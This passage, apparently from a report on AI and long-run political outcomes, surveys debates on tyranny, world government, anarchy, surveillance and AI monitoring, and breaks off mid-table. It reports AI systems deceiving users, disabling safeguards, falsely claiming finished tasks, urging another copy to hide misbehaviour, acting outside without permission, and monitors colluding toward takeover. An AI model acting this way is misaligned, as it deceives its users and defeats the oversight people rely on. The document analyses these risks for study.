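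Both sides rely on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of why elites accepted democracy. When revolution threatens, the rich promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because taking the vote away again would require broad consent or a coup.

Carvalho doubts that the threat of revolt would survive. Goldstein and Salib say this is hard to predict, because new technology could also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and AI systems with their own goals might conflict with rulers. The research on Chinese facial recognition supports Carvalho, at least for now. The alternatives Goldstein and Salib suggest are not very reassuring either. AI systems that bargained with a dictator would do so for themselves, and might leave human citizens no better off.

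Their case is stronger for countries where elections still decide who governs. They point out that rich democracies have long taxed their highest earners heavily, although those earners are few and influential. Voters who lost their jobs to AI would have strong reason to vote for such taxes.

Davidson and colleagues dispute this argument's assumption that a coup remains difficult. If a president could replace the army with obedient robots, voters' desire for redistribution would no longer matter. Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy needs protection, and they include guarding against AI-enabled coups among the liberal measures that could improve the long-term future. There is little evidence on this dispute because no army has yet replaced its soldiers with robots. Even in the 2026 false alarm over the Chinese ship, where AI wrote the report, people planned the boarding and called it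 off.

### A world government by accident

Permanent tyranny would require more than control of one country. Goldstein and Salib note that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in a leading argument that AI lock-in is possible, assume a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path to one if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. Voters and parties that disagree with each other would have little reason to hand permanent power to a single body.

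Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how one project could gain control of the world without anyone else's agreement. A company or government builds AGI that follows the instructions of the project's governing board. The AGI rapidly improves itself until it far surpasses people. The project can then automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from developing similar AI. It might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

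The disputed step is the rapid improvement. If progress is slower, or depends on outside suppliers, competitors will have time to catch up. Forethought says that current evidence cannot rule out a very fast and very concentrated advance, though it does not claim to know how fast progress would be.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government could watch it and take it over. A government project would face only foreign opposition. Other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless they received a copy of the AI. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be even harder to stop.

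Forethought nevertheless suggests that a coalition of democracies would be better than a single government or a company, because the other members could resist one that became authoritarian. It recommends fixed, weighted votes, because a country might otherwise gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The coalition would offer other countries large benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty, to give them less reason to attack the project or steal its AI. Forethought holds these views weakly, and says only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes such arrangements more attractive.

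This advice conflicts with Caplan's warning. A coalition of democracies may be less likely to turn tyrannical than a single state, but if it did, no strong foreign rival would be left to defeat it or show its future leaders a better way to live. Forethought suggests making the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. This is sensible because people may know much more by then about how to govern such a world. But like emergency powers, the arrangement would end on time only if somebody could enforce the deadline against whoever held power.

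## How could the chain end in anarchy?

Scholars of international politics already call the world anarchic, meaning that no authority above countries can make them obey. The world has always been anarchic in this sense, and billions of people live orderly lives in it. The world government that Forethought imagines would end this kind of anarchy.

"Anarchy" can also describe a state that keeps its flag and parliament but loses authority to private powers. For example, a company might run a town with its own guards and courts, and the residents would obey it instead of the government. The word can also describe a breakdown of everyday order, in which nobody reliably stops robbery or settles disputes. Only this second kind of breakdown counts as an endpoint, and only if it covers a wide area and lasts a long time.

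Samuel Hammond discusses all three conditions in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He calls relations between countries anarchic, but mostly forecasts a state that gives way to private powers, with lawless land between private cities. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier call a state that has lost its legitimacy in this way an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a ruler strong enough to keep the peace. Martin's "decay" scenarios come closest to a breakdown of everyday order.

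### Four ways for a government to lose control

Police can cope with a few violent people as long as mass violence is difficult. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if it were easy. If only 10,000 specialists can make a deadly virus, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them would use it in an attack. If AI gives 10 million people the same ability, about ten of them would, and the police will have to find them all.

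Hammond expects a dangerous minority to lead to restrictions on everyone, much as many shared places ban peanuts although fewer than 2 percent of Americans are allergic to them. Airports tightened security for all passengers after 19 men carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. If AI makes ordinary streets and shops as vulnerable as aircraft, people will want that kind of security everywhere, and will buy it if the government can't provide it.

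A government can also run short of money and public support. In New York, taxis' share of the taxi and ride-sharing market fell from about 90 percent to 10 percent in five years, according to Hammond, and private companies took over much of a public regulator's work. Hammond expects AI to shift the work of schools, courts and police to private companies in the same way. Suppose the richest families in a city pay half its taxes, then move to a private district with its own guards and refuse to keep paying for the city's police. The city must cut services or raise other people's taxes, and either gives more families a reason to leave.

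The weak point in this story is the refusal to pay, since parents who choose private schools usually still pay for public ones. Hammond also expects revenue to fall as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's taxes harder to audit, but tax inspectors can use AI too.

Essential services might fail suddenly. In Martin's "Cascading Collapse", hackers working for a rogue state attack another country's financial system with a virus that rewrites itself. The virus spreads globally because much of the world's advanced hardware shares a flawed chip design. Tens of millions of people lose access to their savings and medical records, and some riot and loot. Governments still declare emergencies and take over failing companies, and experts slowly rebuild. Martin compares the damage to a major non-nuclear war, with potentially millions of deaths, but many authorities would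 remain in place.

The last danger is that people stop agreeing on basic facts, including who is in charge. A police officer who receives convincing orders from two people claiming to be the interior minister may obey neither. Hammond compares AI to the printing press, which helped religious and political radicals in England find one another. Parliament's control of the press largely collapsed in 1643, during a civil war that ended with the king's execution. But England had a powerful military ruler, Oliver Cromwell, within five years of the execution, and another king by 1660. The comparison is better evidence that new media can help bring down a government than that they can keep a new one from forming.

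### Hobbhahn's "Catastrophe through Chaos"

*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), an essay by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes a disaster with no single villain or decisive failure. Hobbhahn considers this the typical way for AI to go badly wrong, but also thinks AI development could go very well.

The story begins with AI that sometimes deceives its users and tries to switch off the safeguards that slow it down. Some of its mistakes kill people, but companies keep using it because the benefits still clearly outweigh the harm. Although most people dislike AI, no political movement is strong enough to stop it.

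At least three companies are within six months of one another, and their researchers often change jobs, so no company can keep an advance to itself for long. The United States and China are racing too. Laws are weak, and companies and the armed forces share control of the technology without a clear division of responsibility. No one has a plan for when the president might have to step in.

Progress from AI that can do most jobs to superintelligence then takes between six months and three years. At that pace, people still make the important decisions but don't have time to make them carefully. Developers can control the earlier systems well enough to gain an advantage from them, but have no reliable way to control a superintelligence.

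As a result, five dangers become serious at about the same time. Countries may go to war over AI, or a malicious group may use it to create a pandemic. A company may become too powerful for any government to control, or one country too powerful for the others. Finally, an AI that nobody controls may try to take over.

Companies and governments stay in the race because each expects its rivals to overtake it if it stops. Each can also blame somebody else for it. Eventually one of the dangers becomes an irreversible catastrophe, though Hobbhahn does not predict which.

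Some arithmetic shows why this situation is hard to fix. Suppose each danger has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during the transition, and the five are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41 percent.

Removing one danger completely only lowers this to 34 percent, while halving all five lowers it to 23 percent. Slowing the race might reduce all five at once. One reader of the essay therefore suggests that better coordination could be very valuable, because it would act before the separate dangers arise. Hobbhahn is less hopeful, and recommends that more people adopt a "triage mode" if progress stays fast, concentrating on work that could reduce the risk within a year.

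Another reader objects that the story leaves out a *warning shot*, an accident bad enough to make people act before a worse one. This reader thinks an AI that killed dozens of people in one incident would change politics. Hobbhahn replies that even a severe loss of life would look small beside the benefits of AI by then. The reader's own example suggests that the reaction would vary by country, since French voters continued to accept nuclear power after accidents that turned Germans and Italians against it. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 killed no one but still led to protests and proposals for a "kill switch". Hobbhahn may therefore underestimate how quickly public dislike of AI can turn into political demands, though it is unclear whether those demands would stop a race.

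Readers also questioned the timeline, and one expected AI this powerful in the 2030s or 2040s. So far, progress has roughly matched the original timeline. Hobbhahn expected AI to handle eight-hour machine-learning tasks reliably in 2026, and by February of that year leading models were completing about half of 12-hour software tasks.

None of the five dangers is anarchy. Governments and companies in the essay still function, and several grow stronger. No authority above them could stop the race, so the situation is anarchic only in the sense used in international relations. Like the "hot mess" of many small harms, Hobbhahn's chaos can lead to other outcomes, such as a dictatorship or rule by AI.

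### Hammond's shrinking state

Hammond's forecast comes closer to anarchy. It assumes that AI keeps improving but the US government barely changes. By 2027, AI produces most of what people see online, and countries begin to wall off their networks against intelligent malware. Around 2029, AI matches people at most tasks, and many office workers later lose their jobs. Automated lobbying floods Congress, which responds with hasty proposals that fail.

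In the early 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so companies take their disputes to private AI judges. Regulators can't keep track of the economy. Later in the decade, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and link their doorbell cameras to facial recognition systems. After 2040, many cities become company towns, where checkpoints scan arriving cars and staff test waste water for engineered diseases. People who live outside the cities risk attack by militias and drug gangs.

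In the second essay, Hammond argues that without dramatic technological change, an anarchic world of private cities would "quickly snap back" to central governments. Small territories are easy to conquer, and they save money by merging, sharing laws and defending themselves together. Hammond thinks AI might weaken this pressure to centralize by making it much cheaper to watch people, check contracts and settle disputes without a large state.

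Private organizations might also benefit from AI before governments do. If a camera could detect lies from people's faces, the right not to incriminate oneself would limit how police in the United States could use it. But an employer could secretly film its staff, and a law against lie detectors at work would be hard to enforce.

Cheap monitoring could instead make governments stronger. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the spread of railways and telegraphs across the United States between 1817 and 1905. They found that the federal bureaucracy grew partly because politicians could keep watch on distant officials. A government that used AI in the same way might gain as much as any company town. The forecast therefore depends heavily on governments adapting slowly.

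It also contains a great deal of order, because a city with checkpoints has an authority that enforces rules, even if shareholders chose it. Hammond points out that people who dislike a private organization's rules can leave, but leaving a walled city with militias outside is harder than leaving a gym. Residents who could not leave or vote might live under a small version of excessive state control, with a company in place of the state.

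### Martin's decay scenarios

Martin gives six examples of decay, with the same ten-point scores for plausibility and severity as for the totalitarian scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Metrics | Companies rush out unreliable AI, and people and governments follow its bad advice | 7 | 2 |
| Monolithic Monopoly | One careless AI company becomes too powerful to regulate | 6 | 3 |
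| Cascading Collapse | A virus disables automated banks, hospitals and transport | 4 | 4 |
| Heaven on Earth | People retreat into addictive virtual worlds | 3 | 4 |
| Hell on Earth | AI propaganda spreads ideologies that glorify suffering | 2 | 8 |
| 21st Century Visigoths | Small groups obtain weapons that states can't stop | 5 | 8 |

Decay is a broader category than anarchy because it includes cases where authority stays strong, such as a monopoly that controls politicians or, possibly, a government that follows a cruel ideology. In "Misaligned Metrics", false news and bad automated decisions lead to riots, but Martin expects a state to collapse only in the worst case. Martin mostly treats decay as making society less able to handle a later war or dangerous AI.

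"21st Century Visigoths" is the main exception. In this scenario, AI helps attackers more than defenders, so hackers repeatedly shut down power grids. Terrorists use AI to persuade scientists to join them, which removes one of the main obstacles to making advanced weapons. A poorly funded group in Syria then uses a stolen AI model to design a virus and spreads it in contaminated food. The virus kills more than half of humanity within months. Many governments collapse, and so many survivors can make similar weapons that each attempt to rebuild is vulnerable to another attack.

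Martin gives several reasons to doubt this story. Governments would have far more money and computing power than terrorists, and could use AI to detect attacks being prepared. A few smaller attacks would probably persuade governments to restrict the technology before it spread to millions of people. Martin also finds no weapon that could cause a global catastrophe without scarce materials. The police could therefore monitor some material or piece of equipment, even if the instructions were freely available.

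### How long do states last, and what follows them?

The evidence on how long states last is much better than the evidence on how long disorder lasts. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) covers more than 440 states, from Egypt's first dynasties in 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp defines a state as central institutions that take resources from the people of a territory and impose rules on them by force. The average state lasted 326 years, and empires larger than a million square kilometres averaged only 155, according to Kemp's later book, as quoted in The Tyee (2025). *Cliopatria*, another historical database, covers nearly 700 large political units, most of which, including the largest, also lasted only a few centuries.

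States may become more fragile with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), a study of 324 pre-modern states led by Marten Scheffer, found that a state's risk of ending rises for about 200 years and then levels off. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the 2023 study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other outside shocks are often just triggers, whose effect depends on conditions inside a society. The same AI-driven cyberattack could therefore bring down one government but do little damage to another.

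These figures don't show how often states collapse into anarchy. Kemp's dataset counts Rome's change from a republic to an empire as the end of a state, and does the same for coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Many people may have barely noticed these changes. The dates also don't show how long people lived without a government between one state and the next. Kemp hopes to separate real collapses from changes of ruler in a later version.

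*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gives some idea of what usually follows a state's collapse. In its computer simulation of farming societies in the Old World, about 30 percent of states collapse from within and growing neighbours annex the rest. New states form from the collapsed ones and last around 200 years. The largest empires all collapse from within, because few rivals are strong enough to invade them. Modern economies differ greatly from these farming societies, but a failed state today would also have neighbours with armies.

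Real states have usually returned as well. Wismayer writes in *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, that they came back stronger and with more sophisticated bureaucracies. The period in between was not always terrible for ordinary people. Kemp told Wismayer that in the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, maternal mortality dropped by 30 percent and extreme poverty by 20 percent.

Kemp gave these figures from memory, and they need context. The fallen government had been brutal, and famine killed a great many Somalis in the early 1990s. Some forms of authority also remained in Somalia. Somaliland, in the north, set up its own government in 1991, and clan elders settled disputes elsewhere. The case is good evidence that people can keep some order without a national government, but we can learn little from it about life with no authority at all.

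Kemp rejects the Hobbesian idea that people turn on one another as soon as the state disappears. He cites a survey of almost 3,000 prehistoric skeletons from more than 400 sites, which found only one case of mass conflict. But hunter-gatherers could find their own food and walk away from a fight, while the residents of a modern city depend on pumps, power stations and daily deliveries, and might have nowhere to go. If the water stops, they can die quickly even without any violence.

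### What would make disorder permanent?

In Kemp's theory of why states form, as Wismayer describes it, three conditions help rulers establish themselves: resources that are easy to seize and store, weapons that a small group can monopolize, and land that people can't easily leave. If the theory is right, permanent anarchy would require AI to remove these conditions and keep them from returning.

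AI might weaken rulers' monopoly on weapons. Martin worries that terrorists and militias will obtain cheap autonomous weapons, but Kemp counts autonomous drones among the weapons that powerful groups can monopolize. Both are possible, since a small drone may be cheap even if the advanced chips and factories needed for a large fleet remain scarce.

The other two conditions still favour rulers. Grain helped early states because tax collectors could find it and carry it away. Data centres are harder to move, but they are also hard to hide, and whoever controls their electricity can demand payment. Surveillance and guarded borders make it harder for people to escape. Hammond expects local energy and robot labour to make communities more self-sufficient, which could reduce their need for a central government. But if a community had valuable robots and no army, its neighbours would be tempted to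 seize them.

Attackers would also have to keep winning for a very long time. In an invented model, a new authority becomes secure after 20 years in a row without a successful attack. If an attack succeeds, the authority falls and another starts from nothing. With a constant chance h of a successful attack each year, the average wait for a secure authority is

(1 / (1 − h)²⁰ − 1) / h years.

| Yearly chance of a successful attack | Chance that the first authority becomes secure | Average wait for a secure authority |
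|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 22 years |
| 10% | 12% | 72 years |
| 20% | 1% | About 430 years |
| 30% | 0.08% | About 4,200 years |

At 10 percent, most new authorities fail, but one will probably succeed within a long human lifetime. At 30 percent, disorder could last almost as long as the period Kemp's dataset covers, and for anyone alive it might as well be permanent. That would require attackers to stay equally effective for thousands of years while the authorities they attacked learned nothing.

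Disorder might make attacks harder. Advanced chips come from a few factories that need electricity, clean water and suppliers in many countries, so a worldwide collapse would probably stop production and make weapons that depend on new chips scarcer. Diseases are more worrying because they can multiply without a factory, and survivors might keep old computers with instructions for making more diseases.

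The disorder would also have to be worldwide, or at least leave nobody outside it both able and willing to intervene. Hammond's own forecast does not meet this condition, because in it, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours and restore order by the 2040s.

Anarchy is therefore better seen as a stage than an endpoint, unless cheap weapons keep their advantage through every attempt to rebuild. It could last for decades and kill millions of people. It could also end in something worse, because people without a working government can't regulate a dangerous technology or organize a defence against it. At the end of Hammond's forecast, researchers in a private city have built a machine with billions of times the computing power of all human brains combined. They know that switching on its new model could be dangerous, and no government is left to stop them.

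## Can preventing one endpoint bring about another?

Measures against anarchy or extinction usually give some person or institution more power, which they may keep after the danger has passed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments afraid of AI-assisted terrorism might watch everyone closely and allow only a trusted minority to use powerful AI, and that this could easily go too far and entrench a totalitarian regime. Conversely, a country that keeps its police weak and spreads powerful AI widely to prevent any ruler from becoming too strong may be unable to stop an attack.

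### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far by luck.

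The same discovery could lead to either excessive state control or anarchy. Bostrom imagines two outcomes if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In the milder one, governments ban glass, execute people who keep forbidden materials, and rely on informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring. In the other, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

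The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, even one that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
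- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

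A vulnerable world would have four possible remedies: stopping technological development, changing people's motives, preventing crimes before they happen, or making states cooperate. Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and catastrophic in itself, though slowing the most dangerous research could buy time.

Changing people's motives would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. If 10,000 people want to attack, the chance that they are enough is 80 percent, because that number covers four of the five ranges. Halving their number lowers the chance only to 74 percent. Bostrom's own rough estimate is that halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

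The remaining options are policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world output if it cost $140 per person each year. The system would take years to build, but instructions for a new weapon might spread within hours. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it for oppression.

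The paper argues only that a vulnerable world would be one substantial reason to do this. It sets aside most of the drawbacks and does not conclude that the world should go ahead. It also points out that surveillance can't remove every danger. If a new weapon let whichever country struck first win safely, the attackers would be governments, and tighter control at home might even help them conscript soldiers and spread war propaganda. Only a strong form of global governance would reliably prevent such a war.

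### Replies to the argument

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts the vulnerable world hypothesis with its opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilization is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its own end nearly inevitable. Nielsen finds that many technology enthusiasts treat this second hypothesis as obvious, and argues that it is not obvious.

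Nielsen's example is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they knew enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry. Even so, the example is a good reason not to rely on a long record of safety, which is weak evidence about inventions that depend on new knowledge.

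Other critics object to the remedy. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on Bostrom's argument, concludes that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. This is plausible partly because Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation so low. A disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave nearly seven billion people, who could recover, whereas a worldwide tyranny with near-perfect surveillance might never end. A policy could therefore save many lives and still make a permanent endpoint more likely.

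Surveillance would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack, or 8,000 people worldwide. A system that identifies 99 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other people would miss 80 attackers and flag eight million innocent people, about 1,000 for every real plotter it found. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Officers could spare most of the innocent by investigating before arresting anyone. But the system would still have missed 80 attackers, which would be disastrous if a single attack could kill billions.

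An alternative is to make attacks less harmful. AEI, an American think tank, favours early warning systems and backups for critical infrastructure over "omniscient surveillance", and points out that private companies in competitive markets developed the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. But governments also paid for research and ordered doses in advance, so the vaccines are better evidence for a mixture of public and private effort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and a vaccine does not protect against a nuclear bomb. Partial defences are still useful, because if good vaccines and air filters made engineered diseases much less deadly, there would be less reason to watch everyone who owns laboratory equipment.

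### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson (2019), in *The Narrow Corridor*, argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. The state controls violence, enforces laws and provides services. Citizens who can organize, protest and vote keep it from abusing its power. Free countries occupy a narrow corridor between despotic states and absent ones. Staying in it takes constant struggle, because both the state and the groups that restrain it keep trying to gain power.

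Syria shows how people trying to escape one side of the corridor can end up on the other. In 2011 protests against Bashar al-Assad's dictatorship grew into a civil war, and the state disappeared from much of the country. As many as 500,000 people died, out of a population of about 18 million, and some 11 million fled their homes. The armed group ISIS then captured several cities and ruled them cruelly, so some Syrians went from despotism to disorder and then back to despotism. The government's violence helped cause the war, along with the demand for freedom. Assad's police had tortured children for writing on a wall and killed people who protested about it.

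Acemoglu and Robinson argue that written limits on power are seldom enough. They illustrate this with the Sumerian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which the gods create a rival, Enkidu, to restrain a tyrannical king, but the two men fight, become friends and join forces. British women, by contrast, won the vote after suffragettes organized, broke the law and went on hunger strike.

The theory implies that the state and society can both gain power at the same time. If the police get better tools and citizens get better ways to investigate the police, the country can stay in the corridor. The danger is greatest when one side gains a lot of power before the other can respond.

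### Three ways AGI could upset the balance

Bullock and colleagues think AGI could lead to either excessive state control or anarchy. A government that adopted it much faster than the rest of society could become a "despotic Leviathan". If companies, criminals and citizens adopted it faster, the state could lose its authority.

The first is the discretion of individual officials, who often overlook minor offences. In 2022 Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do. AI that detected every offence could enforce every law perfectly, including bad laws that people tolerate only because the police usually ignore them. It could also make enforcement fairer. The US tax agency's simple software audits many low-income families because their returns are easy to check, and better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

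Bullock and colleagues also expect AGI to lead to more "system-level" bureaucracies, in which a central system makes decisions that officials used to make separately. Such an agency might be faster and more consistent, but a few people could control all of it. It would also have fewer officials who might refuse to take part in an AI-enabled coup.

The third channel is the way citizens tell the government what they want. An AI "digital twin" could learn a person's political views and take part in decisions on their behalf. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that represented someone accurately 99 percent of the time might be a reasonable proxy. But if twins cast every vote in a referendum that should pass by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, and 1 percent of all the votes wrongly switched from yes to no, it would fail by the same margin. A bias in a model that everyone used could cause such a one-sided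 error, whereas random errors in both directions would mostly cancel out.

The proposed safeguards include technology that protects privacy, AI whose decisions people can inspect, human oversight of automated agencies, and local trials of new forms of government. These are sensible, but they don't remove the conflict. Encryption can hide terrorists from democratic governments as well as dissidents from despotic ones. Bullock and colleagues suggest allowing the authorities to break privacy protections under specific, well-defined circumstances, but this leaves open who decides when those circumstances have arisen.

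AI won't necessarily strengthen a government that has it. The paper cites a field study in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the results. A government without such procedures could fall behind private groups even if its AI is as good as theirs.

### Controlling AI or distributing it

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Harvard, July 2026) describes the same conflict as a trade-off between control and distribution. Control means restricting advanced models and AI research to governments or other trusted parties. Distribution means giving many people access and making governments' and laboratories' use of AI more transparent. Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to end well, and wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks.

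The best balance depends on the danger. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. A hospital that can't afford security staff could use AI to install updates and watch its network day and night, so restricting AI might leave the hospital less safe. Barak is less sure about biological weapons. Models can refuse to help make them, but freely available models will eventually provide similar information. Refusals therefore delay access to that information, and governments should use the time to improve vaccines, detect outbreaks sooner and check orders for synthetic DNA.

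A pause in AI development could also reduce one danger and worsen another. Safety researchers would have time to catch up, but inspectors might need very intrusive powers to check that everyone had stopped. A pause could protect leading companies from new competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. Barak still thinks governments should consider a pause if they can verify it, and notes that one proposal, *AI 2040 Plan A*, also calls for complete transparency in research and wide access to AI.

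### From job losses to a first strike

Barak's essay gives a rough example of how a "hot mess" of many small harms could lead to war through a series of understandable reactions. At each step, someone could have decided differently.

| Step | What happens | A decision that could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Many people lose their jobs and blame AI, fairly or not | The government uses the gains from AI to pay for a stronger safety net |
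| Backlash | The public turns against AI, and the building of data centres slows | Companies deliver benefits people can see, and officials deal with their fears early |
| Scarce computing power | Companies save their computing power for the customers who pay most | The government reserves some for hospitals, courts and universities |
| Attack | Terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack | Developers detect the misuse and alert the police |
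| Restricted access | The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public | Legislators restrict only the dangerous abilities, for a limited time |
| Secret arms race | Rumours spread about hidden models, and China starts a secret programme of its own | The two countries report accidents to each other and accept inspections |
| First strike | One side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and attacks | Both sides keep weapons that would survive an attack |

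The stronger safety net, the visible benefits and the monitoring of users are among Barak's own recommendations.

The fifth step matters most for the trade-off, because it is the only one that begins as a safety measure. Restricting access could prevent another terrorist attack, but it would also hide the most powerful models from the public and from foreign governments, which might then assume the worst. A government could reduce that fear by keeping some access open or letting outsiders inspect the hidden models.

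The last decision would help regardless of how the race began. Bostrom notes that nuclear strategists credit submarines with making the Cold War more stable, because neither superpower expected to destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack. An AI system that could find every submarine would weaken this protection, so countries might agree not to build one, although it would be difficult to check that they had complied.

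Some of the steps are doubtful. A shortage of data centres would make computing power scarcer, but it could also slow the arms race. If the United States stopped releasing its best models, China might keep sharing its own to win foreign customers.

Later events partly resemble Barak's story, in which rumours spread after hidden models act in the outside world without permission, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in the 2026 break-ins. In November, Axios reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping them internal would create much the same situation as Barak's fifth step without a terrorist attack or a government order, so preventing the earlier steps would not be enough to keep advanced models public.

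Barak argues against reserving models for internal use. Training the next model and protecting national security are among the riskiest uses of AI, and failures are easier to miss when few people are watching. Barak therefore thinks that if a model is reliable enough for those uses, its developer should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. This is a good reason to doubt that a model too dangerous for the public is safe for its developer to use. It is a weaker reason to release the model, because anyone with an account could then attack it.

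### Can AI systems monitor one another?

Barak's proposal for easing the trade-off relies heavily on AI monitors. They could look for misuse in private conversations without letting any human read them, and check secret government files for abuses of power. An AI monitor's memory, unlike a human inspector's, can be erased afterwards. Monitoring may also deter people who would not be deterred by a refusal. A foreign intelligence officer loses little by asking a model for illegal help if the worst response is a refusal, but may not ask if the request could expose the whole operation.

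This works only if the monitors catch the AI's bad actions. Barak thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they misunderstand instructions or cheat at tasks but don't secretly pursue a long-term goal of their own. In that case, developers can catch more bad actions by adding monitors. If each of ten monitors independently catches half of all bad actions, together they miss only about one in a thousand. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the monitors are all colluding with the AI they watch, adding more can't bring the chance of a miss below 5 percent.

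Barak called the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which increasingly untrustworthy AI systems build their own successors, possible but less likely than it once seemed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, disagreed in an online exchange and expects something close to it to happen. Kokotajlo argues that an AI can turn against people without having a goal unrelated to its task. An AI told to maximize profits might take power from its owners because power helps it make money. Kokotajlo argues that a slight difference in goals is enough if the AI has an opportunity to benefit and its training hasn't instilled anything that would hold it back, such as a strong commitment to honesty.

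On this view, today's models already turn against their users in small ways, such as by falsely reporting that they have finished a task and then making excuses. They do little damage because they have little power. Kokotajlo compares them to employees who sometimes put their careers ahead of their company. A company can tolerate this in most jobs, but it would want to know about it before letting such an employee run all its research.

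Barak replied that what matters for monitoring is whether models collude. Developers regularly use one copy of a model to check another, although a professor would not ask a student to supervise a twin brother's exam. Barak thinks this works because each copy does the task set by its own instructions. It could stop working if models developed lasting goals that stayed the same in every role, or if developers replaced the many separate copies with a single system that knew everything and talked to everyone.

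Another participant pointed to reported incidents in which a model tried to get another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Barak thought it was a good sign that these incidents were detected, and said that widespread collusion had not appeared. The detections are fair evidence that monitors catch some attempts, but nobody can count the attempts they miss. Kokotajlo's warning also matters more as models gain power, because a model's good behaviour when it has few opportunities to misbehave is little evidence of how it would behave with many. If the monitors did collude, a system meant to prevent both terrorism and tyranny could disempower humans by leaving AI in control.

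### How much depends on the design?

Some measures avoid most of the conflict. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that fewer people would own machines for making it. This would make it harder for terrorists to build a disease, without anyone having to read private messages. Barak lists other steps that would help in most scenarios, including research on AI safety, stronger cyber defences, laws against using AI to grab power, and better AI for the courts, legislators and journalists who watch the government.

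Surveillance is harder to make safe, but its design still matters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also suggests AI monitors with erasable memories. Nielsen proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of freedom and privacy. Nielsen notes that Apple knows far more about its customers than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done much less harm. That is encouraging, but Apple can't imprison its critics. Its restraint is also weak evidence of how a government would behave if it feared losing power.

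Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system. In an invented example, five people hold keys to a surveillance network. Each decides independently, approving 20 percent of abusive requests and refusing 5 percent of genuine emergency requests.

| Rule | Chance that an abusive request succeeds | Chance that an emergency request fails |
|---|---|---|
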